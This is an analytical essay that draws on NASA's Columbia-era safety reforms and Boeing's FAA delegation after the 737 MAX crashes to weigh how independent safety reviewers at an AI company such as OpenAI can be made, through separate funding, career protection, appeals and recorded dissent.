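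One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. In one, he advised the programme's manager on safety. In another, he ran a review of launch preparations for headquarters, which required him to independently assess his own work.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. NASA created the office that July, but its head had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. The General Accounting Office objected to this funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it. Two more reviews, in 1999 and 2002, again found that safety staff were not independent enough.

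NASA had a senior safety official at headquarters for more than sixteen years before the Columbia accident, but the shuttle programme still controlled the money and most of the information. OpenAI may therefore not solve its problem just by having its head of safety report to the chief executive again.

### A request for photographs

During the flight, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team asked for photographs of the damaged area. Managers, who had already decided that the foam strike was a maintenance problem, refused. The photographs could have proved that the shuttle was in danger, but the engineers now had to prove it without them. They used a computer model called Crater, although the piece of foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was meant for.

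The board thought that managers had put the burden of proof on the wrong side, and that someone should have asked for proof that Columbia was unharmed. Worried engineers e-mailed one another, but the e-mails never reached the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight. Rodney Rocha, the co-chair of the debris team, kept his concerns within local channels too. A 40-minute briefing on the damage became a three-minute item on the managers' agenda. (OpenAI's warnings of June 2026 also stopped short of the leaders who needed them.)

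Safety staff attended the meetings at all three levels but said very little. The board attributed their silence to a lack of resources and analytical ability of their own. They could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always knew more than they did.

The board recommended creating an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also recommended putting all of the shuttle programme's safety staff under the safety office at headquarters, which would have its own budget.

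The technical authority would also have sole power to grant waivers. The shuttle programme listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had waived its own requirements for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Strict rules do little to restrain managers who can exempt themselves, and this applies equally to an AI company's rules about monitoring or pausing a test.

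### NASA's two lines of authority

NASA adopted the first recommendation across the agency, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. It now has three kinds of technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. They are named individuals who hold their power by formal delegation from the administrator and approve any waiver of the requirements in their field, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*.

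NASA's governance handbook (2023) requires separate appointment and funding for technical authorities. When a decision involves a safety risk, the relevant authorities must formally agree that the risk is acceptable. If people could be hurt, they or their representative must also agree to take the risk. The programme's manager then formally accepts the risk and remains responsible for the outcome. The technical authorities have a much stronger position than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice management may reject.

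Staff who disagree with a decision can appeal. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (Leitner, 2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement important enough to need a timely decision from higher management. The technical authorities guide the dissent through the process, and it can go as far as the administrator. Under an earlier version of the rule, described in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, the dissenter specifically asked for both a decision and a record of the disagreement.

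Suppose Rocha had requested the photographs under these rules and the programme's manager had refused. Rocha could declare a formal dissent, and an engineering authority at Johnson, whom the programme does not pay, would take it up. On the programme's side, the dispute would go from the manager to the head of the mission directorate, the part of NASA that funds the programme. On the technical side, it would go to the director of the Johnson centre and then to NASA's chief engineer. Both lines lead to the associate administrator, who oversees the mission directorates and the technical authorities. If the associate administrator sided with the programme, Rocha could still go to the administrator.

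In 2003 the refusal came from the managers running the flight. Under the current rules, someone not responsible for the schedule would hear the argument before it was settled. But the two reporting lines meet at an official who is also responsible for the agency's day-to-day operations, so they are independent only below that level. Appeals also have to be fast, because Columbia's flight lasted 16 days and a three-week appeal would have ended after the astronauts had died.

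The procedure also depends on someone being willing to start it. Rocha did not forward his concerns in 2003, and a new form might not have changed his mind. A technical authority who already knows about the problem and has a duty to pursue it probably helps more than a form.

### Later evidence from NASA

In February 2017, NASA began an internal review of whether technical authority met the intent of the Columbia report, according to an agency briefing (NASA, 2018). In a later memo, NASA (2018) recorded that its Mission Support Council had ordered no change to the structure or to the independent funding. This shows that NASA's managers were willing to keep paying for the arrangement, but an agency's approval of its own system is only weak evidence that it works.

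NASA's outside safety panel stressed the need for strong and independent technical authority as the agency relies more on private companies, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

The 2024 Starliner mission is less encouraging. Thrusters failed on Boeing's new capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA's investigation found that leaders were "overly risk-tolerant" and that trust between NASA and Boeing had eroded, according to Michigan Public (2026). Managers ignored dissenting views, and people berated safety engineers with their microphones muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the hardware.

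By then NASA had separate funding, technical authorities and a formal route of appeal, but people still treated dissenters badly. NASA eventually chose the cautious option and brought the astronauts home safely in a different spacecraft. The case suggests that a good structure can keep an objection under consideration without making people more receptive to it.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

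A new airliner must meet the safety rules of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. More than 1,000 people at Boeing do this work, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a February 2024 report by an expert panel.

Boeing's engineers prepare evidence that, for example, a flight control system meets a particular rule. A member of the delegated unit, which the FAA supervises, then examines the evidence or watches a test and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the system complies. In this role, the member is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, although Boeing pays the member's salary and many members also do ordinary engineering work for the company.

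On paper, these employees are legally answerable to a regulator for their judgement, unlike any safety reviewer at OpenAI. The 737 MAX crashes were a test of how much this protects them. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), Democratic staff prepared the final report on Congress's 18-month investigation. The report blamed faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and very weak oversight by the FAA. CBS News reported that it also described undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing also had money at stake. If the FAA had examined MCAS closely, it might have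 required simulator training for pilots, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

The committee found "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which these employees failed to give the FAA important information, according to Business Jet Traveler. In 2016 one of them, who reported to both Boeing and the FAA but was paid by Boeing, raised concerns only inside the company, which did not change the design enough. Dual reporting gives a worried reviewer a second person to tell, but this does not help if doing so feels disloyal.

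Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had also ignored warnings from specialist engineers during certification. When the committee published its report, the FAA was still investigating undue pressure on the delegated employees, so the problem had continued after the crashes.

### Boeing's reorganisation

In 2019 Boeing's board accepted a plan for all the company's engineers to report up to the chief engineer, who reports directly to the chief executive. Boeing also set up a product safety organisation whose leader answered to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. In 2021 it moved administration of the delegated unit away from the design engineers and the business units.

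The FAA panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It listed the 2019 change in its history of events but did not judge it separately. Its findings mainly concern the later reorganisation of the delegated unit and Boeing's wider safety system, so they bear only indirectly on the chief engineer's new role.

The panel thought reorganising the unit had helped, because managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with its members or retaliate against them. But managers could still affect members' salaries and furlough rankings. A company supervisor with influence over an engineer's pay and career also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers behaved differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for.

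Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and rarely dealt with their new ones, despite what the panel called an "on paper" change. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. The panel asked for measurements of whether the reforms worked, but Boeing had none. If old reporting lines can survive for two years or more after a reorganisation, the effects of OpenAI's July merger may also take a long time to appear.

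Boeing had started to reward executives for product safety, but safety made up only about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022. Based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, one would expect executives paid this way to give most of their attention to the other 96%.

The panel's evidence has some weaknesses. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, and confidentiality agreements kept proprietary material out of the report. Boeing's critics and its regulator nonetheless accepted the main conclusions. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Senator Maria Cantwell acknowledged that the new structure had reduced the opportunity for retaliation but said interference was still occurring (Senator Cantwell's office, 2024).

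### Money, careers, appeals and records

Separate funding has the best evidence behind it, because safety staff at NASA's centres were not independent while the programmes still paid them, even though NASA had a central safety office. At an AI company, a separate budget would have to cover computing power as well as salaries. Without its own computing power, a safety team would be much like NASA's safety staff, who could attend any meeting but could not run their own analysis.

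Boeing's experience shows why reviewers' careers also need protection. A manager can discourage objections with a disappointing raise or a dull assignment, and it is hard to prove in court that either was retaliation. The director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which the Columbia board admired, is appointed for at least eight years, while members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one year.

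An appeal helps only if the person who hears it is willing to support the reviewer. FAA staff told the expert panel that in some cases FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both Boeing's delegated reviewers and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could fail in the same way if its members settled disputes with executives before hearing from the reviewer who had objected.

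The fourth protection, a duty to record dissent, is the easiest to adopt. Boeing's employees preferred to tell their managers about safety problems, but the panel could not verify that anyone tracked what happened next. Many employees did not trust Boeing's confidential reporting portal to keep them anonymous. The Navy's programme goes further than recording dissent by requiring managers to examine a matter critically themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion. OpenAI now requires a dissent report before a major training run, which is a good start, but the Preparedness Framework has no such requirement for releases.

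### The cost of distance

The Columbia board also criticised NASA for separating some safety engineers from mainstream engineering. These engineers studied how the shuttle's systems could fail together, but had too little influence on its design. More independence would have protected them better, but without more knowledge of the engineering work they would still have had little useful advice to give.

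Boeing had a similar problem in 2024. Some of the delegated engineers outside Washington state felt isolated and had few experienced colleagues to learn from. Design engineers and reviewers were sometimes reluctant to discuss whether a design complied with the rules, partly because a heated conversation could look like interference. The rule against interference, which was meant to protect the reviewers' independence, therefore also limited the information they received.

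Boeing's specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines, once worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area, and the panel considered their cockpit work from that time the best in the industry. Their influence declined after Boeing reorganised, cut jobs and spread its experts out. Supporters of OpenAI's merger could reasonably cite this case.

The organisations that the Columbia board held up as models sought both knowledge and independence. The Navy's nuclear programme regularly moves senior headquarters staff into field jobs. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The board wanted technical authority to be independent of the shuttle programme but held by engineers. It did not think a separate safety office watching from outside would be enough.

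The technical chief's other responsibilities therefore matter. NASA's chief engineer does not run the programmes whose launches he can question. Boeing's chief engineer oversees the people who design its aircraft, but separate business units sell and deliver them. Mark Chen's job at OpenAI combines parts of the chief engineer's and programme manager's roles, which the Columbia board thought NASA should keep separate.

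### Accidents as evidence

Investigators begin with a disaster and look for its causes, so they do not visit organisations with the same structure that never had one. Suppose that 90 of every 100 organisations with dangerous technology make their safety staff depend on the projects they check, and that this has no effect on safety. About nine in ten accidents would still happen in such organisations, and investigators could truthfully report the dependence each time. (These numbers are invented.)

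The Columbia report is better evidence than that, because the board traced the effects of the safety staff's dependence from the budget to the missing analysis to the silence in meetings. But the board could not test whether independent safety staff would have changed the outcome. Independence also does not guarantee good judgement. In 1996 NASA's outside safety panel reviewed a plan to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia board later found that the change had further weakened an already weak safety system.

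The board's favourable examples have the opposite bias, because it chose organisations known for good records. The board reported that 2.9% of the launches checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. But the two groups may have used different rockets, and the Air Force could probably accept more testing and longer delays than a commercial customer.

The shuttle's later record does not settle the matter either. It flew 22 more times without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011. NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three without any reform. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so even a longer run of safe flights would not have shown that technical authority was the reason.

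A NASA technical authority has power largely because engineers have already agreed on requirements, such as how much load a part must bear, and a manager who can't meet one has to ask for a waiver. An AI company would find this hard to copy because AI researchers have few requirements that clear. Someone who refused to approve a new model would often have to defend the standard as well as the refusal, and would need to know the model about as well as the people who trained it.
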